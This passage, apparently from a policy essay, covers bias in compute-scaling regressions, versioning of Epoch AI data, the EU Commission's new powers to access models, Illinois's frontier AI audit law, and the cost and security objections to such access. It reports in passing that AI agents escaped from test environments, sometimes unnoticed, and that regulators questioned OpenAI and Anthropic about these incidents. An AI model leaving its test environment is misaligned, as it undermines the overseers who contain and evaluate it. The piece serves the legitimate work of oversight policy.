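The sample shows half the true rise. If closed models scored no differently from open ones at the same compute, omitting the large closed models would not bias the slope, but the estimate would rest on less data. Fitting separate lines for open and closed models would remove the bias for the open ones. If the data contain no large closed models, no statistical adjustment can show how those models behave, so the paper should limit its conclusion to models whose developers disclose enough for an estimate.

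Errors in the compute figures can also flatten the fitted line. Suppose true compute varies between models with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the estimates scatter randomly around the true values as widely as Epoch's labels allow. The measured slope would then be about 8% too low if all the estimates were "Confident", 27% if "Likely" and 45% if "Speculative". Rerunning the regression on only the "Confident" models is a quick check for this.

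Finally, the researcher has to state in the paper which copy of the data they used. Epoch AI reports searching automatically for new models every week, and it also revises existing figures. For example, the sixfold rise in its estimate for GPT-4.5 would move the model's point by 0.8 of a power of ten. The older estimate came from benchmarks, so if Epoch based the newer one on hardware, the researcher's filter would exclude GPT-4.5 from the older copy of the data but keep it in the newer copy.

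Epoch AI's study of Chinese models gives the date of its data snapshot, 7 January 2025. A researcher should do the same, save the file, and list the models that the filters removed. They should also record the column names, because these may not match the documentation. For example, DataHub's copy from March 2026 has a column for post-training compute that doesn't appear in Epoch's guide to its fields.

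### Questions that need a company's own records

Outside analysts can't answer some questions about an AI developer. Only the developer's records can show how much synthetic data it generated and discarded, or how often its agents left a test environment without anyone else noticing. Testers may need the same access as the developer's staff to find out whether its safeguards work.

Until recently, EU officials depended on companies to offer access to their models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a new model for cybersecurity work, and that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not agreed on access.

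Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order changes and impose fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers set by training) and the systems that run it, and can require every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

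The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

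In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission can't obtain logs that nobody kept, so the duty to keep them matters as much as the power to request them.

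The EU's powers are also limited for older models. Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run, came out in July 2025. If xAI offered it in the EU then, the Commission may have to wait until 2027 to require full compliance.

Illinois has taken a different approach by requiring outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must pay for an independent audit every year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham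 & Watkins. For a company of that size, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so fear of bad publicity may encourage compliance more than the fine does.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits will be fairly narrow. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, auditors will check whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework. An audit could therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

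In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show how much such access can reveal. But an invited evaluator, unlike a regulator, cannot insist on seeing a document, and the company can withdraw its promise.

### Cost, secrecy and security

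The first objection to compulsory access is that audits and evaluations take time from a developer's engineers, and few outside organisations have the skills to do them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves roughly a year and a half to build that expertise. The revenue test in Illinois does at least exempt small developers. Simple requests also take little work to answer, since a company that has planned a large training run will already know roughly how much computing it needed.

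The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve, and independence rules may make it worse. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert had with an AI developer in the previous 12 months. An organisation that had worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI under contract might therefore be less suitable for an official evaluation, although it would know more than most about how to do one.

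Developers also worry that disclosing details of their training methods could help competitors. The EU rules forbid the Commission from disclosing business secrets from its proceedings. If a company under investigation asks for unredacted evidence, which could include a rival's documents, only named outside lawyers and technical experts can read it. These protections answer much of the objection, but they mean the public may never see the evidence. The trackers will improve only if regulators publish something from what they collect, such as the number of incidents of each type. In Illinois, according to Carahsoft, developers will have to publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days.

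Security is the most serious objection. If a regulator holds a copy of a model's weights, thieves have another target. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect its access, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. The Commission has since started to build secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission's rules require outside experts to follow security protocols. However, switching off a developer's logs would also remove one way of detecting an intruder using the evaluators' account.

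The best protection is to ask for no more access than the question requires, and the EU rules already say that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. To check whether a model passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Office needs records of how many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation, along with the computing used for synthetic data, but it doesn't need the weights. A test of dangerous capabilities can often use the same kind of connection customers use, with the safeguards turned off. Evaluators who need to examine the weights could do so on the developer's premises, which would avoid making another copy.
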